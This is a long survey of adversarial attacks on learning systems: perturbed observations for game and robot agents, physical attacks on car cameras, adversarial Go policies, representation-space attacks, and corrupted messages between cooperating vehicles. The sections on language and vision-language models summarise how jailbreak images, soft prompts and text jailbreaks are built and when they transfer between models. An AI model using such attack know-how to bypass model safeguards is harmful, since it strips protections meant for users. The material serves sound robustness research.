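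Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an attacker to this model and called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each step runs as follows:

1. The world is in state s.
2. The attacker shows the agent s + δ instead. This false observation must belong to a set B(s), for example everything within an L∞ distance ε of s.
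3. The agent chooses an action with probabilities π(a | s + δ).
4. The reward and the next state depend on that action and on the true state s.

Let V(s) be the total future reward the agent can expect from state s under the strongest attack, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. For a fixed policy, V satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

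The false observation ŝ appears only as an input to the policy. The term γV(s′) accounts for later consequences, so the strongest attack may do less immediate damage in order to steer the agent into a worse state.

An ordinary decision process has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. Zhang and colleagues built a three-state example in which this is no longer true once an attacker perturbs the agent's observations. Without an attacker, the best policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. If an attacker makes the first state look like the second, and the other two look like the first, the agent takes the wrong action in every state and earns nothing. An agent that ignores its observations and acts at random still earns something. Under attack, no single policy is best in every state of this example.

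They also proved a limit on the damage. If no allowed perturbation shifts the policy's action probabilities by more than D (the largest change in the probability of any set of actions), an attack costs at most

2 · (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · R_max · D

where R_max is the largest possible reward in one step. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the multiplier of D is 19,802, while the total reward can never exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.5%. It is more useful as a reason to train policies whose actions barely change under perturbation than as a guarantee for any particular agent.

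### Why an attacker may wait

Suppose a delivery robot earns one point for each of 100 steps. A wrong turn usually loses it 0.1 points, because it corrects its course at the next step. At step 11 it passes an open staircase, and a wrong turn there ends the run, so it loses the remaining 90 points. An attacker who perturbs the robot's observations to cause a wrong turn at every step except step 11 takes away 9.9 points, while one who does so only at step 11 takes away 90. If we counted errors, as we do for a classifier, the first attack would look 99 times worse.

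Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, timed their attack by how much the agent's choice of action mattered. They measured this by subtracting the probability of the agent's least preferred action from that of its most preferred one. In the video game Pong, an agent might give "up" a probability of 0.90 and "down" 0.04 as the ball arrives, a difference of 0.86. When the ball is far away, all the actions are about equally good and the difference is close to zero. The attack perturbs the image only when the difference exceeds a threshold, to push the agent toward its least preferred action.

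Across five Atari games, perturbing about 25% of the steps reduced the score as much as perturbing all of them. Fewer perturbations also give a defender fewer chances to notice the attack. The method uses the agent's preferences between actions to choose when to attack, so it could miss a critical moment when the agent doesn't strongly prefer any action.

Lin and colleagues also tried to steer agents to a chosen state. They trained a model to predict future video frames, used it to plan a series of actions leading to that state, and perturbed each observation so that the agent took the next planned action. In three of the five games, this worked more than 70% of the time for states up to 40 steps away. It worked less well in the two games with many randomly moving enemies, where the predictions were less accurate.

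### Early attacks on game-playing policies

The first experiments of this kind used the fast gradient sign method at every step. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained agents on four Atari games with three learning algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). A game frame has no label, so they treated the trained policy's preferred action as correct and raised the loss on it.

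A change of 0.001 per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more in many cases. This is less than half a brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the frame in that format would erase the change. The result shows how sensitive the policies are, but an attacker could deliver such a perturbation only by writing directly to the network's input.

They also tried an L1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes, and these attacks lowered the scores the most. Each input contained four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values, so the same average change of 0.001 allowed about 28 pixels to go from black to white. In one Pong example, the attack added a false ball below the real one.

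Perturbations computed on one policy also harmed another that had learned the same game with the same algorithm but from different random weights. They usually did less harm to a policy trained with a different algorithm, though L1 perturbations remained nearly as effective in most cases. Two agents that learn a game by trial and error see different playthroughs during training, so shared training examples cannot fully explain why the perturbations transfer.

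### Training a policy to resist

Adversarial training, the most durable defence for image classifiers, did badly when Zhang and colleagues applied it directly to agents, with an attacker perturbing half of the steps during training. They compared it with a training penalty on how much any allowed perturbation can change the policy's actions. The table gives average scores without an attack and under the strongest attack they tried. Hopper and Humanoid are simulated walking robots.

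| Task | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Penalty on changed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 → −21 | 10 → −21 | 21 → 21 |
| Bank Heist | 1,308 → 56 | 1,126 → 9 | 1,245 → 1,006 |
| Hopper | 3,168 → 734 | 174 → 42 | 3,523 → 1,403 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 → 884 | 234 → 98 | 6,624 → 6,074 |

Pong scores range from −21 to 21. The attacker could change each pixel of the Atari games by only one brightness step. The Hopper agent lost more than half its score. Adversarial training probably failed because an agent collects its own training data. If an attack spoils its early attempts, the agent may rarely see a good run.

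The choice of attack matters as much for agents as it does for classifiers. On another walking robot, an attack guided by the value estimates the agent had learned in training lowered its score only from 4,620 to 4,589. When Zhang and colleagues instead guided the attack with a separately trained, more stable estimate of how good each action was, the score fell to 914.

### Robots that follow spoken or written instructions

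A vision-language-action model controls a robot's movements using camera images and an instruction in words. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents attacks on such models that exploit the spatial nature of robot movement. Some only disrupt the task, while others are meant to cause a particular movement.

*Annie* (2025) classifies possible harm by physical measures such as the robot's speed and its distance from a person. Its test set contains nine safety-critical scenarios and 2,400 sequences of video and actions. An attack model breaks a long-term goal into perturbations of single frames. The attacks succeeded more than half the time in every safety category, and versions that perturbed only some frames also worked.

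According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, one attack reduced a robot model's task success to zero with a patch in the camera's view, and another used a single image to freeze the robot's decisions. Both are denial-of-service attacks, which keep the robot from doing its task. This may be easier than making it take a specific wrong action. Almost any disturbance can make a robot drop a cup, but making it hand the cup to the wrong person requires a specific series of movements.

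An attacker can also alter the instruction. In a 2026 study, small edits to the wording reduced task success by 20.6% on average, according to a summary in the security company Promptfoo's database, *Agentic Robot Instruction Attack*.

In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) disrupted robots with carefully chosen lighting. They found that adversarial training, the usual countermeasure, left the models unable to use colour properly. A robot trained to ignore coloured light may also ignore the difference between a red block and a green one, even when its task depends on it.

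Changing the objects themselves can have similar effects. Goel, Wang and colleagues, in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, searched in simulation for object shapes that made a robot fail. On a real arm, these shapes reduced the success rate from 90% to as low as 22.5%, and further training on them restored it to up to 90%. The camera shows these objects accurately, and the right movement may change with the shape, so this tests how well a policy handles unusual objects, not false observations.

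Agents that operate a computer from screenshots fit the same formal model. The true state is what the computer's programs are doing, the observation is the screenshot, and the action is a click or a keystroke. An attacker who controls one picture on a web page can change only that part of the observation, as with an adversarial patch. The agent can easily undo a wrong click on "next page" but perhaps not one on "send payment", so the timing of an error matters here too. Readable text that an agent mistakes for a command is a separate problem, because the text's meaning misleads the agent rather than a faint change to the pixels.

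### Robot arms with blurred cameras

In November 2026, Robocurve, which builds open-source tests for robots, published a study called RoboSpoof. The Russian news report *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026) describes its design. Five general-purpose models took turns controlling a real two-armed robot through three cameras. The models were Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Each received five hazardous instructions that it was supposed to refuse, such as stabbing an object that was in fact a baby doll, or mixing bleach with ammonia.

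The researchers ran 300 trials with clear images, 300 with every frame blurred, and 300 with frames altered to make the hazard look harmless. In the altered frames, for example, an apple replaced the doll and bleach bottles carried drink labels. The models attempted the task in 27% of trials with clear images, 88% with blurred ones and 97% with altered ones. Gemini 4 Argon attempted 45% of the tasks with blurred images, while the other four models attempted 97% to 100%. All the tasks were hazardous, so it is unclear whether Gemini recognised more hazards or was more inclined to refuse.

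Neither change is an adversarial example in the strict sense, since the researchers did not compute a small perturbation against any network. A person would also see an apple in the altered frames, so that condition mainly confirms that a model cannot refuse a danger that its input does not show. The blurred condition is more informative because most of the models continued even though they could no longer tell what was in front of the arm.

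The containers were empty and the electrical socket had no power. A separate AI model judged whether the robot had attempted each task, and nobody checked where the objects ended up, so the percentages measure how often the robot decided to attempt a task, not how often it would have injured someone.

Robots can also fail to refuse when nobody tampers with the cameras. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on an earlier Robocurve test with three models and a different set of trials. It recorded 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. So the 27% figure for clear images is specific to the models and tasks in RoboSpoof.

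According to Antipov, the researchers want robots to stop when they lack information, even if the user tells them to continue. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* goes further and argues for safety layers that work even when the model is wrong, such as protected zones around people. Such a limit would reduce what a fooled policy could do, but it would not make the policy harder to fool. It would still need reliable sensors to find people.

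### Road signs, stripes and scratched lenses

In the physical world, an attacker usually can't set individual pixels and has to use light, paint or objects. Laskov (2026), in *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways*, describes Sandeep Gupta and Roberto Passerone's survey of attacks on car vision. Its examples include a flashlight that makes the system read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h, and a T-shirt print that hides its wearer from the system.

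In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* reported a weakness in stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing the views of two lenses. The system finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted, which is called the disparity. Then

distance = focal length × gap between the lenses / disparity

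Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the lenses are 0.2 metres apart. A car 20 metres away has a disparity of 10 pixels. If the car carries stripes that repeat every 5 pixels in the image, the system may match a stripe with its neighbour. The measured disparity is then 15 or 5 pixels, and the car seems to be about 13 or 40 metres away.

Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two universities in Japan, found that repeated patterns can cause distance errors in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, part of the vehicle seemed close enough to trigger automatic braking. Fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker. Since conventional algorithms also make this mistake, it comes partly from how systems match repeated patterns, not only from what a network has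 learned.

To address that cause, the team changed the conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested the approach in simulation and on a real vehicle at the university's controlled site.

A second camera does not always protect against a perturbed image. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), marks on the cover of one lens distorted a commercial stereo camera's distance estimate even though the other lens was clean. None of the image-cleaning methods in the study fully removed the effect. During the day, two of them left roughly 30% to 45% of the error.

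All these physical tests used research models, separate components or a controlled site. None measured how often an attack would make a commercial vehicle in traffic brake or crash. Many vehicles combine cameras with radar or other sensors and follow objects over many frames, which may correct a false reading. An attack's success rate against one depth estimator is therefore not an estimate of its success rate against a whole car.

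### Beating a Go program with legal moves

An agent can also fail when its observations are accurate. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, which they call an adversarial policy, to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The opponent learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. The researchers could give KataGo's network any position and read its output, but they had no access to its weights.

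The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. With a simple rule against early passing, KataGo beat it in all 1,000 test games. The researchers then trained another adversary against the patched program. It lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo often predicts victory with more than 99% confidence until one move before the capture.

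KataGo chooses moves by searching through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. The second adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo plays well above the level of the best human players. More search helps, but it isn't a practical defence, because the adversary still won 82% of games at one million visits and 72% at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

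The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by exploiting a specific blind spot. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it had never played in training.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes adversarial policies from perturbed observations. In the state-adversarial model, the attacker changes what the agent sees but not the environment, whereas an adversarial policy changes the environment through its own actions and the agent sees the result correctly. The rules of the game are the only limit on such an opponent, since it has no original input to stay close to and no perturbation budget.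 A defence that keeps a policy's actions stable under small input changes therefore offers no assurance against an opponent that takes a hundred moves to set up an unfamiliar position.

### How far the Go defences helped

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained the ring trap. The original adversary soon won almost no games. After further training against the new network, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

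In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two other defences. One alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
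|---|---|---|
| Training on trap positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on trap positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But training that adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. Nearly all the successful adversaries still used some form of the ring trap, with small differences that a person would handle easily. One used a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 network.

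The transformer result suggests that the convolutional design did not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program plays only against opponents that choose moves as it does and may never explore such positions.

Defending against any one known adversary took little computation. In the nine-round defence, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest developing either more efficient ways to generate varied attacks or training methods that keep a population of different opponents.

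## Does an attack on one network's internal representation work on another?

Input perturbations often transfer between networks. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (first version October 2025) argues that representation-space attacks, which change the numbers inside a network, usually do not transfer unless both networks arrange their representations in the same way.

### The same function with the channels swapped

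Suppose network A turns each input into two numbers and uses the first as its score. Network B computes the same two numbers but stores them in the opposite order and uses the second. The two networks give the same score to every input, and both answer "yes" when the score is positive. For one input, the correct answer is "no":

| | A stores | A's score | B stores | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
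| Original input | (−0.2, 0.7) | −0.2 | (0.7, −0.2) | −0.2 |
| Altered input | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.3 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.3 |
| 0.5 added to the first stored number | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.3 | (1.2, −0.2) | −0.2 |

Changing the input fools both networks. Adding 0.5 to the first stored number fools A but has no effect on B, which does not use that number.

Whether an attack on A works on B depends on how the score uses the two numbers. If the score were their sum, A's most effective perturbation would raise both numbers equally and would work just as well on B. If the score were the first number minus the second, the perturbation that raised A's score would lower B's by the same amount.

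### Rotating the whole representation

The general argument replaces the swap with any rotation. Let A's representation φ(x) contain H numbers, and let its score be

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where w is a list of weights. Network B stores Qᵀφ(x) and uses the weights Qᵀw. Q is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. The rotations cancel, so B's score is (Qᵀw) · (Qᵀφ(x)) = w · φ(x), the same as A's.

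If an attacker changes the input to x + δ, both scores become w · φ(x + δ), so every input perturbation harms both networks equally.

If the attacker instead adds δ to the stored numbers, A's score rises by w · δ and B's by (Qᵀw) · δ. These are equal only if (Qᵀw − w) · δ = 0. With an L2 budget of ε, the best attack on A is δ = εw/‖w‖, which raises A's score by ε‖w‖. B's score rises by R times as much, where

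R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖²

R is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. It equals 1 only if Qw = w, so the attack keeps its full effect only if the rotation leaves the attack's direction unchanged. This is a case of the gradient rule for transfer. The two networks have identical gradients with respect to the input, but their gradients with respect to the stored numbers are w and Qᵀw, which may point in quite different directions.

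If Q is equally likely to be any rotation or reflection, Qw is equally likely to point in any direction. R then has an average of zero, a variance of 1/H and a typical size of about

√(2/(πH))

For H = 512, the width of the last hidden layer in a ResNet-18, this is about 0.035. An attack that raises A's score by 10 would typically move B's score by about 0.35, up or down with equal chance. The probability that |R| is at least t is at most 2·e^(−(H−1)t²/2). For t = 0.2, this bound is about 0.00007, so the chance that at least a fifth of the harm carries over to B is below 1 in 10,000.

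The researchers acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation, and that their model leaves out the effects of starting weights and training data order. Real networks may also differ by less than a random rotation, since reordering a layer's units along with their weights never changes what a network computes, but many other rotations do once the layer replaces negative numbers with zero. For a random reordering, the average of R is (w₁ + … + w_H)² / (H‖w‖²), which is zero only if the weights add up to zero. Some harm could therefore carry over even between networks that store their features in random order.

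### Classifiers and language models

The researchers trained ten ResNet-18 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. They computed perturbations of either the pixels or a hidden layer's output that worked across many images. Pixel perturbations fooled the other networks about as often as the network they were computed for, or slightly less often. Hidden-layer perturbations fooled the network they were computed for but had little effect on the others, whichever layer the researchers attacked. The revised paper reports the same contrast for ImageNet classifiers.

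Because the ten networks had the same design and training data, the attacks on internal representations must have failed to transfer because each network happened to arrange its representation differently. Networks can therefore share fragile features, as the success of the pixel attacks suggests, but store them in different directions.

*Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, 2019) describes an attack that alters pixels to disturb a chosen layer's features, rather than changing those features directly. On measures of targeted transfer, it beat competition-winning attacks by more than 30%. Because the perturbation is in the pixels, each network converts it into its own internal representation.

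The researchers attacked language models with soft prompts, which are lists of vectors placed before the user's text that need not match any real words. They aimed to jailbreak the models, which means making them comply with requests their developers trained them to refuse. They divided eight models into three groups by vector length, because a vector of 2,048 numbers does not fit a model that expects 4,096. The attacks almost always failed on other models in the same group. Success on the source model also varied greatly with the random starting point, and the researchers say this instability limits what they can conclude about language models.

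### Text and images in vision-language models

Two failures in 2024 involving vision-language models, which answer questions about images, prompted this work. In the common design, a vision encoder turns the image into numbers, a small network called a projector converts these into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 such models. Each jailbreak image worked on the model it was made for but had almost no effect on others, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. Images made for eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

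Schaeffer and colleagues found that attacks transferred only between "highly similar" models, a term they had no mathematical definition for. Four models started with identical parts, including the same untrained projector, and were trained on overlapping data. An image made for one of them raised the rate of harmful answers on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. Attacking eight close relatives of a target raised the target's rate almost to the maximum, unless the target had gone through an extra training stage.

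Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, tested Chameleon, which has no separate projector because it converts images and text into tokens of one shared vocabulary. Converting an image to tokens blocks the gradient, so they computed their images through a smooth approximation of that step. Some of the images stopped working when Chameleon processed them normally, so their failure on other models is little evidence about transfer. Images of another kind still worked for 47.5% of requests on the 7-billion-parameter model. They worked for none on the 30-billion-parameter version. On LLaVA-1.6, a projector-based model, they worked for 10.0%, compared with 8.8% without an attack.

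Text attacks did better in the same study, though not consistently. One developed on ten example requests succeeded 41.3% of the time on LLaVA-1.6, but one developed on twenty succeeded only 7.5%. No text attack succeeded more than 6.3% of the time on the larger Chameleon model.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* makes a more direct comparison. The researchers computed eight text jailbreaks, each on a pair of vision-language models, and tried each one on 14 others. Every jailbreak transferred to some of them, at rates that varied by model. They conclude that all these models receive text in a shared form, while each model's projector converts images in its own way. If so, an image attack would behave like a representation-space attack, even though the attacker changes pixels.

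To check this, they compared how different models represented 100 photographs. Just after the projector, no two models had similar representations, but models with the same language model had nearly identical ones by the final layer. When the researchers skipped the projector and perturbed the numbers that enter the language model, the attacks transferred. This suggests that the projector is the obstacle, at least in models that have one. They also suggest that Chameleon models represent images too differently for attacks to transfer, but this is untested.

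The fact that each model has its own projector can only be part of the explanation, because image classifiers also have their own weights, yet pixel perturbations transfer between them. Projectors must also differ in which unusual patterns they respond to, perhaps because training makes them behave alike on ordinary images but leaves their behaviour on strange ones undetermined.

### When two models share an arrangement

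If misaligned representations block transfer, attacks should transfer between models whose representations are aligned. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned one Llama 3 language model on three different datasets and saved a copy every 200 steps, up to 800. Including the original, this gave 13 models with different weights. Soft prompts made for one model consistently worked on others, often as well as on the model they were made for.

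They compared the two models' representations of 100 text samples in two ways. Average cosine similarity measures how closely the models' vectors for the same text align. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities among the texts within each model, so rotating all of one model's vectors together does not change the result.

| | Average cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned versions of one model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 |
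| Independently developed models | below 0.05 | about 0.4 to 0.99 |

Some independent models therefore had almost the same pattern of similarities, but their vectors pointed in unrelated directions. Attacks between such models failed, as expected from the rotation argument.

The fine-tuned models are alike in almost every respect, so this experiment does not isolate alignment as the cause. The researchers call alignment one sufficient condition and leave open whether there are others. They also warn that nobody has proved that either measure captures what determines transfer.

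### Image attacks that do transfer

In 2025, Kai Hu and colleagues published image attacks that transfer to vision-language models whose weights the attacker cannot see. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success rates against recent commercial systems. The attack changes each colour value of a photograph by at most 16 of 255 brightness steps to make a model describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. Jia, Qin and colleagues computed the perturbations on five open networks and tested 1,000 photographs on each closed model.

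| Closed models | Average success | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models in the main test | 75.0% | 67.2% (GPT-5.4) | 82.2% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Five newer models, August 2026 | 66.7% | 55.7% (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 81.2% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |

Another language model compared descriptions of the altered photograph and the chosen picture, and a similarity score of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as success. One earlier attack succeeded only 0.1% of the time in the main test, so a failed transfer may be due more to the attack than to the models.

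These results are consistent with the rotation argument, because the attacker changes pixels, but they contradict a broad reading of the claim that images act like representation-space attacks on vision-language models. Whether an attack transfers probably depends on its goal. Every projector has to pass on what a picture shows, so a perturbation that makes a vision encoder detect a dog should have a similar effect in many models. No ordinary picture means "ignore your safety training", so an image that makes a model do this may depend on the peculiarities of one projector. The attacks also differ in scope, since Jia and colleagues altered each photograph separately, while Schaeffer and colleagues sought a single image that would work with any harmful request.

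In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) report a jailbreak image that works across many requests and on models it was not made for. They attribute earlier failures to overfitting to a single model. Image jailbreaks can therefore transfer between models, though this is hard to achieve. Schaeffer and colleagues had explicitly said they were not claiming that transferable attacks were impossible.

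*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested 33 text jailbreaks on 20 open models and found that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer if it is strong on the source model and the two models have similar representations. Transfer increased when the researchers made models more similar by training one on another's harmless answers, which is better evidence that similarity causes transfer than a correlation alone. Jailbreaks that play on a persona transferred far more often than jailbreaks written in cipher. Input attacks therefore also transfer better between similar models, but they do not require the models to use the same coordinates.

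### Are representations converging?

If large models came to represent the world in the same way, attacks on their representations might start to transfer between them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such convergence is under way. They found that as vision models and language models grow, the distances between items in their representations become more alike. They suggest that both kinds of model are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal reality behind appearances.

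Part of this trend comes from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two effects that make larger models look more alike even when their representations are unrelated:

- Measures such as CKA give unrelated representations a score that grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples.
- Researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs and two 48-layer models offer 2,304, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

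To correct for both, they shuffled the items so they no longer matched between models, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The trend in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. The same items were still nearest neighbours in different models, but the distances between them differed. The first effect may also have inflated the CKA scores of the independent language models above, which were computed from only 100 samples with thousands of dimensions each.

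*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers connected all the items in each model's representation using links with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models shared. After the same correction, larger models generally shared more links. This trend flattened as the researchers required the links' lengths to match more closely.

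Vision and language representations may never match fully, because pictures and captions contain different information. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, describe two photographs of small birds whose captions have a cosine similarity of 0.97, while the images have −0.06. Across a large collection of captioned photographs, similarity scores for the same pair of items typically differed 3.3 times as much between a vision model and a text model as between two text models. The researchers conclude that no linear map can match the two kinds of representation, and that scaling up will not change this.

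Their comparison also found that models processing the same kind of data can have very different patterns of similarities. Two versions of the vision model DINOv3 differed only 1.3 times as much as the two text models did, but DINOv3 and the image half of CLIP, which learned from captions, differed 10.9 times as much.

### What convergence would change for an attacker

According to the paper that makes the rotation argument, a single representation-space attack might one day work on many models if the convergence hypothesis is right. The agreement found so far would not be enough, because two models can represent the same items as neighbours while their vectors point in completely different directions.

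Two representations can agree perfectly on similarities and still use different coordinates. Gideoni and colleagues prove that two representations with identical similarities are related by a linear map that preserves distances. In the rotation argument, this kind of difference defeats an attack, so an unaltered perturbation would still usually fail.

But an attacker who could run the same inputs through both networks and read both sets of stored numbers might be able to estimate the map Q and use it to convert the perturbation. In the two-channel example, the attacker would notice the swap and add 0.5 to B's second number instead of its first. The soft-prompt experiments did not test this, because they applied each perturbation unchanged. Convergence would make the conversion more accurate, which would matter most where attackers can observe the representations they want to change.

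*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* proposes that mismatches between networks' internal representations are a natural defence against attacks on those representations. A developer could strengthen this defence by ordering the hidden units differently in each copy of a model, which doesn't change the model's answers. This would not stop attacks on the input, and an attacker who could estimate the ordering could reverse it.

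The defence also conflicts with any design in which networks must understand one another's representations, such as vehicles that exchange learned features. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) examined systems that map data from many fields into one common space. When the researchers perturbed the representation, most of the mapping layers were no more fragile than an ordinary network, but one system, OpenGraph, collapsed under a perturbation a fifth as large. An attacker who could change only the input could break three of the six systems. How easily a system broke depended on how directly its final stage used the shared representation, not on its accuracy on unperturbed data.

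## What can a corrupted message do when agents share learned features?

An attack on one neural network usually fails on another because their internal representations differ. But agents that share learned representations must be able to use what they receive, so an attacker who controls one agent can put a perturbation directly into the other agents' calculations.

### Why agents send features instead of raw data

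A car's sensors can't see past a lorry, but a car on the other side may have a clear view. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, compare three kinds of data that cars could share. Raw sensor data keep every detail but need too much bandwidth to be practical, because cars have to send updates 10 to 20 times a second. Lists of detected objects need very little bandwidth but leave out finer detail. Most research systems compromise by sharing feature maps. A feature map is a grid laid over the area around the car, with a list of learned numbers for each cell.

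Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, describe the exchange in two steps. Each agent i uses an encoder F to turn its sensor reading xᵢ into a message mᵢ = F(xᵢ). The receiver then computes

Z = G(m₁, …, m_N)

where N is the number of agents, including the receiver, and G combines the messages and detects objects. If an attacker controls agent i and adds δ to its message, the receiver computes G(m₁, …, mᵢ + δ, …, m_N) instead. The receiver's own cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) may be working perfectly. The error enters afterwards, when G combines the messages, so better sensors on the receiving car would not keep it out.

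An attacker can also corrupt a message without controlling the sender, by perturbing its sensor reading by η. The sender then transmits F(xᵢ + η), which equals mᵢ + δ for some δ, so the receiver's calculation is the same as before. This attacker doesn't need to break into any car, but has less freedom, because δ must be a change that some sensor reading can produce. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that false signals aimed at a car's lidar can corrupt its feature map. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) also counts faulty sensors as a source of corrupted messages.

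### One altered message

Tu and colleagues pioneered attacks on shared feature maps, testing them on two systems. The first used two to seven cameras, standing in for a fleet of drones, to view objects on a table from different angles. In the second, up to seven cars shared features from simulated lidar scans based on recordings of real drives, and a network called V2VNet combined the features.

One agent in each scene was malicious and could change each number in its message by up to 0.1. It used projected gradient descent to make the receiver miss real objects and detect objects that weren't there. The researchers measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. A detection counted as correct only if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box was at least 70% of their combined area.

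The attack reduced average precision from 82.2 to 7.6 with two cars, from 89.9 to 52.3 with four, and from 92.9 to 76.2 with six. In the table-top scenes with two cameras, average precision fell from 66.3 to below 1. Random noise of the same size had no effect in either system.

The attack on the cars took only one gradient step per frame. Lidar scans a tenth of a second apart are very similar, so the attacker could start from the previous frame's perturbation and keep improving it. When the attacker had to start afresh for each frame, precision with two cars fell only to 57.0.

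### Dilution, medians and several attackers

More honest cars weaken the attack partly through dilution. If the receiver takes the plain average of the messages,

(m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N

then adding δ to one message moves the result by δ/N. A change of 0.1 moves the average by 0.05 with two cars, by 0.025 with four and by about 0.017 with six. If k attackers all add the same δ, the average moves by kδ/N.

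Dilution is only part of the reason. Three attackers among six cars can move a plain average as far as one attacker among two, yet precision was 35.1 with six cars and 7.6 with two. The group of six also has more uncorrupted views of the scene.

Dilution also requires the change to each message to be limited in size. An attacker who can send mᵢ + Nδ moves the average by the full δ, however many honest cars take part. A median is harder to move. Suppose four honest cars report 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for some feature and an attacker reports 5. The average is 1.24, but the median is still 0.3. With only two cars, a median doesn't give this protection because one honest car is not a majority.

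Tu and colleagues compared several ways of combining the cars' messages. Each cell gives average precision without and with one attacker.

| How the receiver combines messages | Two cars | Four cars | Six cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.1 → 0.9 | 89.3 → 12.9 | 92.4 → 41.8 |
| V2VNet, with averages | 82.2 → 7.6 | 89.9 → 52.3 | 92.9 → 76.2 |
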